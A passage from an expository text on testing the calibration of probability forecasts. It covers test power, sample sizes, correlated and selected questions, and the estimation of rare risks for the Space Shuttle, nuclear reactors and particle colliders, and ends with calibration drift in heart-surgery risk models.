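*Validation of Default Probabilities* warns that the choice of groups matters too. If the hospital combines patients with forecasts of 30% and 70% into one group, the 46% rises to 86%, because the two errors nearly cancel.

Spiegelhalter's z needs no groups. It compares the forecaster's Brier score with the score she should expect if her probabilities are right. For the hospital the expected score is 0.150 and the actual score was 0.162, a difference of 1.2 when added up over 100 patients. Dividing by the standard error of that sum gives

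$$z=\frac{\sum_i(y_i-p_i)(1-2p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(1-2p_i)^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}=\frac{1.2}{2.135}=0.56.$$

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be significant at the 5% level. Calibrated forecasts would give a value at least 0.56 from zero about 57% of the time, so the hospital's errors are compatible with chance, even though they look large in a diagram.

The factor $1-2p_i$ makes this test miss some miscalibration. It is zero for a forecast of 50%, so those forecasts don't affect $z$, and it is negative above 50%. Suppose that 40% of the patients given a 30% risk have a complication, and so do 80% of an equally large group given a 70% risk. Every estimate is ten percentage points too low, yet $z$ is exactly zero for any number of patients. This matters little for estimates of rare harms, where the factor is always close to 1 and $z$ mainly compares the total number of events with the expected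 total.

### Why a pass proves little and a fail may not matter

If the patients given a 30% risk actually had a 40% risk, the binomial test would reject the hospital's estimate only 29% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the power of the test. The wrong estimate would pass the other 71% of the time, nearly as often as a correct one.

Researchers often overlook sample size when they interpret calibration tests. *Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry* treats a Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value of 0.210 as showing that a model "fitted the data well", although it also reports that no test of this kind is very accurate with a sample of 100. The p-value means only that a correct model would do at least this badly about a fifth of the time.

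Passing a test on one set of cases may also be little evidence that a method will pass on another. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* applied Spiegelhalter's test to several methods of predicting whether a repeated experiment would again give a significant result. One method passed easily on 18 experiments in economics, with a $z$ of 0.8, but failed badly on 73 in psychology, with a $z$ of 5.2. The larger sample explains only part of the difference, and the rest is because the method worked much worse in psychology. For a given degree of error, $z$ grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, so a $z$ of 0.8 on 18 experiments would have become about 1.6 on 73.

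Very large samples cause the opposite problem. No real forecast is exactly right, and with enough data a test will detect any error. *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care* (2007) simulated intensive care patients whose death rate differed from the predicted rate by 0.4%. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected the predictions in 10% of simulations with 5,000 patients, 34% with 10,000 and 100% with 50,000.

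Bank supervisors regularly face this problem. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that estimates a default rate of 0.83% when 0.92% of borrowers default. The estimate passes the binomial test with 500 or 3,000 borrowers and fails with 50,000. Even so, the largest sample should reassure the supervisor most. With 500 borrowers, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the record reasonably well) runs from about 0.4% to 2.2%, so the true rate could be more than twice the estimate. With 50,000, the interval runs from 0.84% to 1.01%, so the true rate is probably no more than about a fifth above the estimate.

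Reporting this interval is therefore more useful than reporting a pass or a fail, especially if the analyst decides beforehand how large an error would matter. It also makes a bad result harder to excuse afterwards. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification*, a study of kidney injury in patients with sepsis, reports a Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value of 0.11 in the patients used to build the model and 0.002 in the patients used to check it. The study notes that the test is sensitive to sample size and calls the model adequately calibrated, partly because the curve looked acceptable. That may be right, but the test is not a check on the model if only passing results count.

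### How many cases are enough

The number of cases needed depends on the stated risk $p_0$, the true risk $p_1$ that the test should be able to detect, and how often one is willing to be wrong. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's handbook of statistics, is

$$n\ge\frac{(a\,s_0+b\,s_1)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2},\qquad s_0=\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)},\quad s_1=\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}.$$

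The term $a\,s_0$ allows for random variation when the stated risk is right, and $b\,s_1$ allows for it when the stated risk is wrong. For a 5% total chance of a false alarm across both directions and an 80% chance of detecting the error, $a$ is 1.96 and $b$ is 0.84.

| Stated risk | True risk | Cases needed | Events expected if the stated risk is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 172 | 52 |
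| 10% | 15% | 316 | 32 |
| 1% | 2% | about 980 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 9,900 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 99,000 | 10 |

For the rare harms in the last three rows, the number of events matters more than the number of cases. Showing that a small risk is twice as high as stated takes enough cases to expect about ten events at the stated risk and observe about twenty. That number of cases is roughly 10 divided by the stated risk.

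The formula is approximate, and NIST recommends adding $1/(p_1-p_0)$ cases to correct for this. The correction raises 316 cases to 336 and 99,000 to about 109,000. An analyst who only wants to detect estimates that are too low can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and reduces the uncorrected 316 cases to 253.

Larger errors take far fewer cases to detect. If the true risk is 0.1% and the forecaster said 0.01%, about 3,000 cases are enough, because two events among them would justify rejecting the forecast. The replication study had only 21 social science experiments, but all four of its statistical methods failed on them, with $z$ between 3.4 and 7.2. A few dozen forecasts can therefore show that a forecaster is badly wrong, but they can't show that one is good. Records in which the harm has never happened need other methods.

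### Outcomes that share a cause

All these calculations assume that one outcome tells us nothing about the next. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that the statistical theory of reliability diagrams in meteorology has relied on the same assumption. When outcomes tend to go the same way, $n$ cases carry less information than $n$ independent ones. If the cases fall into clusters of $m$, and any two outcomes in a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

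$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 100 questions on five subjects, with 20 questions on each and a correlation of 0.3 between questions on the same subject, the effective number of questions is 100/6.7, or about 15. The standard error for forecasts of 30% rises from 4.6 percentage points to 11.9. Writing more questions about the same five subjects adds little information, because the effective number cannot exceed 5/0.3, or about 17. Spreading the 100 questions over twenty subjects would raise it to 45.

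Even tiny correlations matter in large groups. The Basel Committee calculated how many defaults it takes to reject, at the 1% level, a bank's estimate that each borrower has a 1% risk of default. It did this first for independent defaults and then for defaults with a correlation of only 0.41%. With 1,000 borrowers, the threshold rises from 19 to 35. With 10,000, it rises from 125 to 322, more than three times the expected 100. By the formula above, those 10,000 borrowers provide about as much information as 240 independent ones. Borrowers in the same year share the same economy, so another year of data adds far more information than thousands more borrowers from that year.

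Casellina and colleagues examined loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 European banks from 2017 to 2024, using a one-sided binomial test on 2,250 groups of borrowers with similar ratings. The test flagged estimates covering 16.7% of the lending as too low. When they allowed for borrowers defaulting together, and for bad years following bad years, the share fell to about 3%. That is less than the 5% that such a test would flag by chance if every estimate were correct. This is plausible because the banks' estimates were on average about 1.5 times the actual default rate. However, the Basel Committee warns that tests which allow for correlation can detect only fairly obvious miscalibration.

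Questions about a single technology tend to resolve the same way. Twenty questions about whether AI systems will pass various tests by the end of next year all depend on how quickly the systems improve, and one new training method could change most of the answers. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each answer has an 80% chance of being "yes" if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. But she will probably see about sixteen "yes" answers or about four, and a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level that treats the questions as independent will reject her forecasts about 80% of the time.

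A gambler can exploit this. If he says 80% to all twenty questions, his expected Brier score is 0.16 if progress is fast and 0.52 if it is slow, while hers is 0.25 either way. He does worse on average but beats her about half the time, and in a contest with many entrants someone like him is likely to win. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* for questions that depend on the 2024 US presidential election. They quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new questions, so that each election or pandemic affects only one period.

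Paleka and colleagues also argue that calibration can penalise useful forecasts, and their example shows how linked questions can mislead. A hundred questions ask whether each of a hundred cardinals will become pope. Someone who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the favourites wins, so she appears to be miscalibrated, because 20% of the cardinals she gave a 10% chance were elected. But her forecasts implied a 50% chance that one of the five would win, so a single conclave in which one did is not evidence of miscalibration.

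### Which questions are in the record

A large sample does not help if the way people chose the questions distorts the result. Forecasting sites publish questions that their users find interesting, usually ones whose answers seem uncertain. Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 events a 2% chance each and 20 of them happen, so she is calibrated. The site publishes only the 100 events that its staff consider uncertain, and because the staff know things that she doesn't, these include ten of the 20. In the published record, 10% of the events she gave a 2% chance happened. Dawid's theorem does not apply here, because it covers only cases selected using information that was available to the forecaster.

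The choice of questions also limits how far a good result generalizes. Paleka and colleagues point out that of 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a widely used test of AI forecasters, 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. Good calibration on those questions is weak evidence of good calibration on rare accidents.

The timing of forecasts also matters. A forecaster who gives a dam a 10% chance of failing this year may have cut that to 0.01% by 30 December. The last forecast will almost always look right, but it is useless to anyone who had to decide in January whether to repair the dam. Scoring every daily forecast doesn't solve the problem, because it counts one outcome 365 times. It is better to score forecasts made a fixed time ahead and to report the results for each interval separately.

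Dropping unresolved questions can distort the results the most. Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether some disaster will happen within ten years, and each disaster has a 10% chance, spread evenly over the decade. After one year, about ten disasters have happened and about 990 questions are still open. If the evaluator scores only the resolved questions, events forecast at 10% appear to happen every time.

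Paleka and colleagues found this problem in two datasets. One was limited to questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, but it included questions such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of the questions in the other dataset were trivial for the same reason. They recommend including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the evaluation date. In the disaster example, an evaluator could instead ask for a one-year forecast, which would be about 1%, and compare it with all 1,000 cases.

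Questions written afterwards from news reports have a similar bias, because newspapers seldom report that nothing happened. One such dataset includes a question nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, about whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024.

Mistakes in recording outcomes add a further error that more data cannot remove. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool decided how questions had resolved. An error rate of 1% hardly affects a check of forecasts near 50%. But if a harm really happens in 0.1% of cases and 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, it will appear to happen in about 1.1% of cases, and a correct forecast will look eleven times too low.

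## How is a very small probability checked when the event has hardly ever happened?

Suppose that a hospital has given a new anaesthetic to 600 patients and none of them has died. The observed death rate is zero, but nobody would conclude that the drug can't kill. If each patient independently has a risk $p$ of dying, the probability of no deaths among $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. The highest risk that fits this record reasonably well is the one that gives it a 5% chance:

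$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If an event has not happened in n independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of a hospital's 600 patients died from a procedure, the limit is 3/600, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the risk of death is below 0.5%. If one patient had died, the limit would be about 4.7/600, or 0.8%.

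Supporting a claim that the risk of death is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients without a death. A drug with a risk of 1 in 10,000 will usually fail this test, because there is a 95% chance of at least one death among 30,000 patients. For an 80% chance of no deaths, the true risk would have to be about 1 in 134,000.

Bayesian methods start with a view of which risks are plausible and update it with the record. Laplace's rule of succession treats every risk from 0 to 1 as equally plausible beforehand, and after $k$ deaths among $n$ patients it estimates the risk as $(k+1)/(n+2)$. For the hospital this is 1/602, or 0.17%. But the rule gives the first patient a 50% chance of dying, which is absurd for an anaesthetic. Suppose instead that experience with similar drugs suggests a risk of 1 in 10,000, and that the doctors give this as much weight as a record of one death among 10,000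 earlier patients. After 600 more patients without a death, their estimate is 1 in 10,600. The 600 patients hardly change the estimate, so it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the drugs are similar.

### Loans that almost never default

Banks have the same problem with loans to governments and large financial institutions. A bank may need a probability of default for every rating grade, even those in which no borrower has ever defaulted. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche calculate an upper confidence limit for each grade, assuming only that the bank has ranked the grades correctly.

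Suppose a bank has 200 borrowers in grade A, the safest, 300 in grade B and 500 in grade C, and none has defaulted. For grade C, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/500, or 0.60%, on the probability of default. Grade B can be at most as risky as grade C, so the most prudent assumption is that the two are equally risky. Pooling their 800 borrowers gives grade B a limit of 0.37%. By the same reasoning, grade A's limit uses all 1,000 borrowers and is 0.30%. On its own, grade A would have had a limit of 1.5%, higher than grade C's, only because it has fewer borrowers. With pooling, three defaults in grades B and C would raise grade A's limit to about 0.77%, even if no grade A borrower defaulted.

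The result depends heavily on the confidence level. With no defaults, grade A's upper limit is 0.07% at 50% confidence and 0.69% at 99.9%, and the bank can't determine from the data which level to use. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) proposes a Bayesian estimate, which avoids this choice but still requires the bank to choose starting assumptions. The paper notes that critics found Pluto and Tasche's results too conservative, although many banks seem to use their method. When defaults were only weakly correlated, the Bayesian estimates were about as high as the upper limits at 50% to 75% confidence. Laplace's rule falls in the same range, because $1/(n+2)$ is roughly the upper limit at 63% confidence.

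### How little quiet years show

Imagine that one engineer puts a dam's risk of failure at 1 in 100 a year and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. The dam then stands for ten years. This favours the second engineer by a factor of only

$$\frac{0.9999^{10}}{0.99^{10}}\approx 1.10.$$

That is less than half a deciban. It would take 231 years without a failure to favour the second engineer by a factor of ten. A failure in any one year would favour the first engineer by a factor of 100, enough to cancel about 460 years without one.

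Observing a thousand similar dams would settle the disagreement within the decade, provided that they fail independently, because the first engineer expects almost 100 failures and the second expects one. For many of the disasters that worry people most, there is no such group to observe. Spacecraft and nuclear reactors fall in between. They have had few accidents, but enough flights and years of operation to compare their record with the probabilities analysts calculated beforehand.

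### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* explains that NASA had preferred to rely on sound design rather than quantitative risk analysis.

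The 24 safe shuttle flights before *Challenger* was lost could not settle the disagreement, because they showed only, with 95% confidence, that the risk per flight was below about 12%. The loss was much more informative, because the probability of at least one in 25 flights was 22% under the engineers' estimate and 1 in 4,000 under the managers'. *Columbia* was lost in 2003, and the programme ended with two losses in 135 missions, which Big Think calculates as a rate of about 1.5%. The probability of two or more losses in that many missions was 39% under the engineers' estimate and about one in a million under the managers'.

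The engineers were also far too optimistic about the early flights, according to NASA's later analysis. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience and the shuttle's latest risk model to calculate what the risk had been at earlier dates. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) reports the results, citing the newspaper Florida Today: 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives a slightly lower risk for the first flight, 1 in 12.

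These retrospective figures also come from a model, so they need checking. The figures in the newspaper imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, and NASA lost one shuttle. They give a 25% chance of one loss or none, so the record is consistent with them, but a considerably lower risk would fit it at least as well.

Safe flights did little to reduce the shuttle's risk. Hamlin found that it barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main causes. It fell by about 40% with the redesign after *Challenger*. It later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the orbiter.

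Benjamin and colleagues also took what NASA had learned from the two accidents out of the risk model. They concluded that the actual risk just before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time, so about four-fifths of the risk came from dangers that NASA did not know about or had underrated.

For other rockets, Benjamin and colleagues compared the initial failure rate from all causes with the part that came from known causes. The ratio was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed in a great hurry, and 3 for the American Atlas. It was about 1 for Delta, because its designers had already replaced the parts that proved unreliable in its predecessor, Thor. The failure rate typically halved over about 40 flights. Benjamin and colleagues suggest using such ratios as a safety margin for new systems. This seems sensible,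 but the ratios vary tenfold, and it is hard to know which to choose for a technology with no close predecessor.

### Nuclear reactors

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first detailed probabilistic assessment of a nuclear plant. Analysts listed the ways equipment could fail, estimated the probability of each chain of failures, and added the results. They estimated that an American commercial reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a core meltdown.

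Benjamin and colleagues count three such accidents worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If the risk were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents would be 0.75, and the probability of three or more would be 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year. That range includes 1 in 20,000, so the estimate seems too low but cannot quite be ruled out.

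The size of the error depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents from known risks | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |
| All accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| Melted reactors | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 times |
| Accidents up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |

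The first row includes only Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues classify the other two accidents as risks that the analysis had missed. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the *Reactor Safety Study* had not considered, and at Chernobyl, the operators made a kind of error that risk analyses did not yet cover. Leaving these accidents out is a fair way to test how well the analysts estimated the risks they had thought of, but somebody who lives next to a reactor needs to know the total risk, including the risks the analysts missed.

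The third row counts Fukushima three times because three of its reactors melted down. All three meltdowns followed the same earthquake and tsunami, so they are not independent evidence of how often accidents happen, although each matters for how much radiation escapes.

Benjamin and colleagues use the last row to argue that the risk in 1975 may have been ten times the estimate. But the period in that row ends shortly after the second accident, and that choice of endpoint raises the rate. The fourfold figure is better supported, though it compares a forecast for American reactors with a worldwide record that includes a Soviet design and in which only one of the three accidents happened in the United States.

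### The chance that the argument is wrong

In both records, much of the danger lay outside the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a general argument about very small probabilities. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the expert's argument is sound. An expert who calculates a probability gives us only $P(X\mid A)$, while we want

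$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose that an argument gives a disaster a probability of one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of disaster if it is, then

$$P(X)=0.000001\times0.99+0.01\times0.01\approx0.0001.$$

The argument therefore supports a risk of about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the expert's figure. About 99% of that estimate comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it would hardly change if the expert had calculated 1 in a billion instead. For a risk that the expert puts at 10%, allowing for a flaw makes almost no difference.

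A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never face retraction. They distinguish errors in theory, models and calculations:

- Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists of his time did not know that radioactive decay produces heat.
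- The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but left the decay of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, for instance by producing "strange matter" that converts everything it touches. One analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

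Physicists have suggested even smaller numbers for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Such a number may follow correctly from the theory, but nobody can be that sure the theory is right.

If an expert estimates a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the expert's argument raises the probability, because almost any other value is higher. When the estimate is moderate, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the expert said.

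Ord and colleagues say that independent arguments can help establish that a risk is tiny, even though some chance of error always remains. In the example above, suppose a second argument also has a 1% chance of being flawed, independently of the first. The probability that both are flawed is then 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in a million. The LHC's safety report used this approach. It argued that microscopic black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would not lose their electric charge in the way the dangerous scenario requires, and that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would have been destroyed long ago. But arguments by the same physicists, using the same theories, may share flaws.

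If every harmless-looking act might conceivably destroy the world, the argument could seem to forbid dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. In a related problem, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", someone demands action by describing an enormous harm with a tiny probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) raises this problem against the principle that a large enough danger deserves attention even if it is improbable. It argues that the problem does not matter for AI, because the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny, but that argument does not solve the problem for colliders.

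Ord and colleagues' argument also applies to itself, since it may contain a mistake. They consider a report that estimates a probability of one in a billion, which their method raises to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's estimate should stand, the weighted average of the two figures is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

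A more serious difficulty is estimating the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. If this risk is one in a million instead of 1%, the total risk in the earlier example falls from 1 in 10,000 back to one in a million. Refuting a safety argument returns us to the probability we assigned before we heard it, which may itself have been very low, so it does not show that something is dangerous. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use for the LHC. They calculate that, if the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed and society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the LHC would be acceptable only if the risk given a flaw were below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument, but they don't give an argument for a higher one.

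Their method is therefore much better at showing that a calculated risk of one in a billion is not credible than at replacing it with another number. It also doesn't discredit every small probability. A one-in-ten-million chance of winning a lottery is believable because the mechanism is simple and millions of tickets have tested it.

### Learning from near misses

A precursor is a lesser event that forms part of the path to a worse one, and it is useful because it happens more often. Suppose that a certain kind of near miss occurs 20 times in 1,000 reactor-years and leads to core damage 1% of the time. The implied risk of core damage is 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, there would be an 82% chance of no core damage in those 1,000 reactor-years, so a count of core damage accidents alone would probably be zero.

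The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its precursor programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Plants must report certain faults and incidents, and analysts set aside about 85% of the reports after a first screening. For serious cases, they change a risk model of the plant to match what happened and recalculate the probability that the core would have been damaged.

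A simplified plant shows how this works. If it loses outside electricity, it needs one of two diesel generators. Each fails 5% of the time, independently, and if both fail, the operators have a 20% chance of not restoring power in time. The probability of core damage after a power loss is therefore 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.05%. Now suppose that the plant loses outside power while one generator is broken. The analyst sets that generator's probability of failure to 1, and the result becomes

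$$1\times0.05\times0.2=1\%.$$

The NRC calls this the conditional core damage probability. It does not fall to zero because the second generator happened to start.

If a generator was broken for a month but outside power never failed, the analyst calculates how much the fault increased the risk during that month. Suppose the plant loses outside power once in 30 years on average, so the chance of losing it in a given month is about 1 in 360. If outside power fails, the broken generator adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk. The fault therefore increased the risk for that month by 0.0095/360, or about 1 in 38,000.

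The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if either figure is at least one in a million, and as a "significant precursor" if it is at least one in a thousand. It also defines inspection ratings numerically. For example, a fault of "very low safety significance" is one that raises the probability of core damage by less than one in a million.

| Date | Plant | What happened | Calculated probability |
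|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1 | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire, and the reactor lost all its emergency core cooling | 40% |
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse | A pressure relief valve stuck open | 0.1% |
| March 1978 | Rancho Seco | Faulty instruments misled the operators, and a steam generator ran dry | 30% |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Inspectors found cracked nozzles and a damaged reactor vessel head, along with other faults | 0.6% |

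Eighteen months after the event at Davis-Besse, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the core partly melted. The NRC had no precursor programme at the time and analysed the Davis-Besse event only in retrospect.

The probabilities of the significant precursors from June 1973 to January 1979 add up to about 0.9, which is the expected number of meltdowns in that period. The United States had a meltdown two months later. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the probabilities are calibrated, since there was only one accident, and Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for 0.7 of the total.

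Serious near misses are now so rare that they pose the same statistical problem as accidents. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of the danger unless we also know how serious they were. The NRC found no increasing trends and concluded that plants are managing risk effectively, but with only two serious events in a decade, even a doubling of their rate would be hard to detect.

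The objection about flawed arguments also applies to precursor analysis. Operators observe how often near misses happen, but the probability that a near miss becomes an accident comes from a model, which may leave out the step that matters. The shuttle programme had a near miss on mission STS-27, when debris damaged the heat shield so badly that the aluminium beneath it began to burn. Big Think notes that losing this shuttle as well would have raised the loss rate from 1.5% to 2.2%. NASA kept flying with the problem, and similar damage later destroyed *Columbia*.

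### Disasters that nobody could record

Anyone who checks the record will find that human extinction has not happened, whether the risk was high or low, because nobody would be left to check if it had. This limits what we can conclude about the LHC's safety from its years of operation without destroying the Earth.

Ord and colleagues discuss the argument that colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived billions of years of cosmic rays, which often have more energy than a collider can produce. But the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even in a universe where most planets are destroyed. By then, the collider in New York had been running for five years on a safety case that ignored this.

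Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument by using the date the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, on planets that had not had much time to be destroyed. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. They estimated that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. This estimate depends on a model of when planets formed, so it can be wrong in the ways already described.

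Survival may still be some evidence about the size of the risk. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same logic, humanity's survival is evidence that the risk is low, because survival was more probable if the risk was low. The opposing view is that survival is not evidence either way, because any observer would see it whether the risk was high or low.

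Whether survival counts as ordinary evidence about extinction risk matters little over ten years but a great deal over 300,000 years, roughly the age of our species. If it does count, ten years of survival favour an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 over one of 1 in 100 by a factor of only 1.10, while 300,000 years favour an annual risk of one in a million over one of 1 in 10,000 by a factor of about eight trillion. If it doesn't count, survival favours neither risk in either comparison.

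Evidence from places where nobody's life depends on the outcome avoids much of this problem. The LHC's safety report used white dwarfs and neutron stars, which cosmic rays also strike. If the rays produced black holes that destroyed these stars, astronomers on Earth could see that the stars were missing. Disasters that kill many people but leave survivors also enter the historical record, although the worst may be underrepresented.

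Extinction creates a further problem for scoring forecasts, because nobody would be left to record it. If one forecaster gives it a probability of 10% this century and another gives 0%, anyone who compares them in 2100 will find that it didn't happen, and both the Brier and logarithmic scores will favour the forecaster who said 0%. These scores encourage honest forecasts only if someone would be there to record either outcome.

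## How is a loss of calibration noticed and corrected?

Calibration drift is a change over time in the relation between forecasts and outcomes. A surgeon whose risk estimates matched her patients' death rate five years ago may now treat older patients, with better anaesthetics and a new technique. Her estimates can then go wrong even if she makes them the same way.

Drift can come from a changed base rate, a changed mix of cases, or a changed relation between the evidence and the outcome. Suppose a hospital estimates the risk of a complication from one warning sign in the blood. It estimates 20% for patients with the sign and 5% for those without it, and at first both figures are right. The table shows 1,000 later patients under each kind of change.

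| What has changed | Without the sign (estimate 5%) | With the sign (estimate 20%) | Expected complications | Actual complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% of 800 | 20% of 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Base rate: the odds halve for everyone | 2.6% of 800 | 11.1% of 200 | 80 | 43 |
| Mix of cases: more patients have the sign | 5% of 600 | 20% of 400 | 110 | 110 |
| Relation: the sign means less than it did | 6.5% of 800 | 14% of 200 | 80 | 80 |

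When the odds halve for everyone, every estimate is too high by 0.69 in log-odds, and the patients' ranking by estimated risk stays the same. When the sign becomes less predictive, the estimates are too high for one group and too low for the other. The predicted and observed totals still agree, but the calibration slope has fallen from 1 to 0.55, and the estimates distinguish less well between patients who have the outcome and those who don't.

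The changed mix doesn't affect calibration in this example, because the estimates are right for both kinds of patient. Few real models are right for every kind of patient. Suppose half the patients without the sign are young, with a 2% risk of a complication, and half are old, with an 8% risk. If the hospital ignores age, its estimate of 5% for the whole group is calibrated. But if old patients later make up four-fifths of the group, 6.8% of the group will have a complication, even though the risk at each age is the same as before.

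### Heart surgery and kidney injury

EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports its performance on 317,292 operations from British and Irish records between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average estimate was 5.6%. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8% and the average estimate had risen to 7.6%. Deaths therefore fell from about three-quarters of the expected number to little more than a third. The AUC, which measures discrimination, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the loss of calibration.

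Two of the causes seem to have worked together here. Patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their scores. Surgery also became safer, which may have led surgeons to take on riskier patients. EuroSCORE would have misled a hospital that used it to judge its surgeons. In 2011, a unit with average patients could have had twice the national death rate and still had fewer deaths than the formula predicted.

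A revised formula, EuroSCORE II, came out in 2012. van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tested it on all 103,404 heart and chest operations in a Dutch registry from 2013 to 2019. It overestimated deaths throughout, with the ratio of actual to expected deaths ranging from 0.50 to 0.95 across three-month periods. Some of that variation is due to chance, which can easily move a count by a fifth when an average period has only 103 deaths. Planned operations fell from 75% to 54% of the total, but van Dijk and colleagues found that this large change in the mix of cases made little difference to the formula's performance. The calibration slope stayed close to 1, so the problem was mostly that the estimates were too high overall, as they had been from the start of the period.

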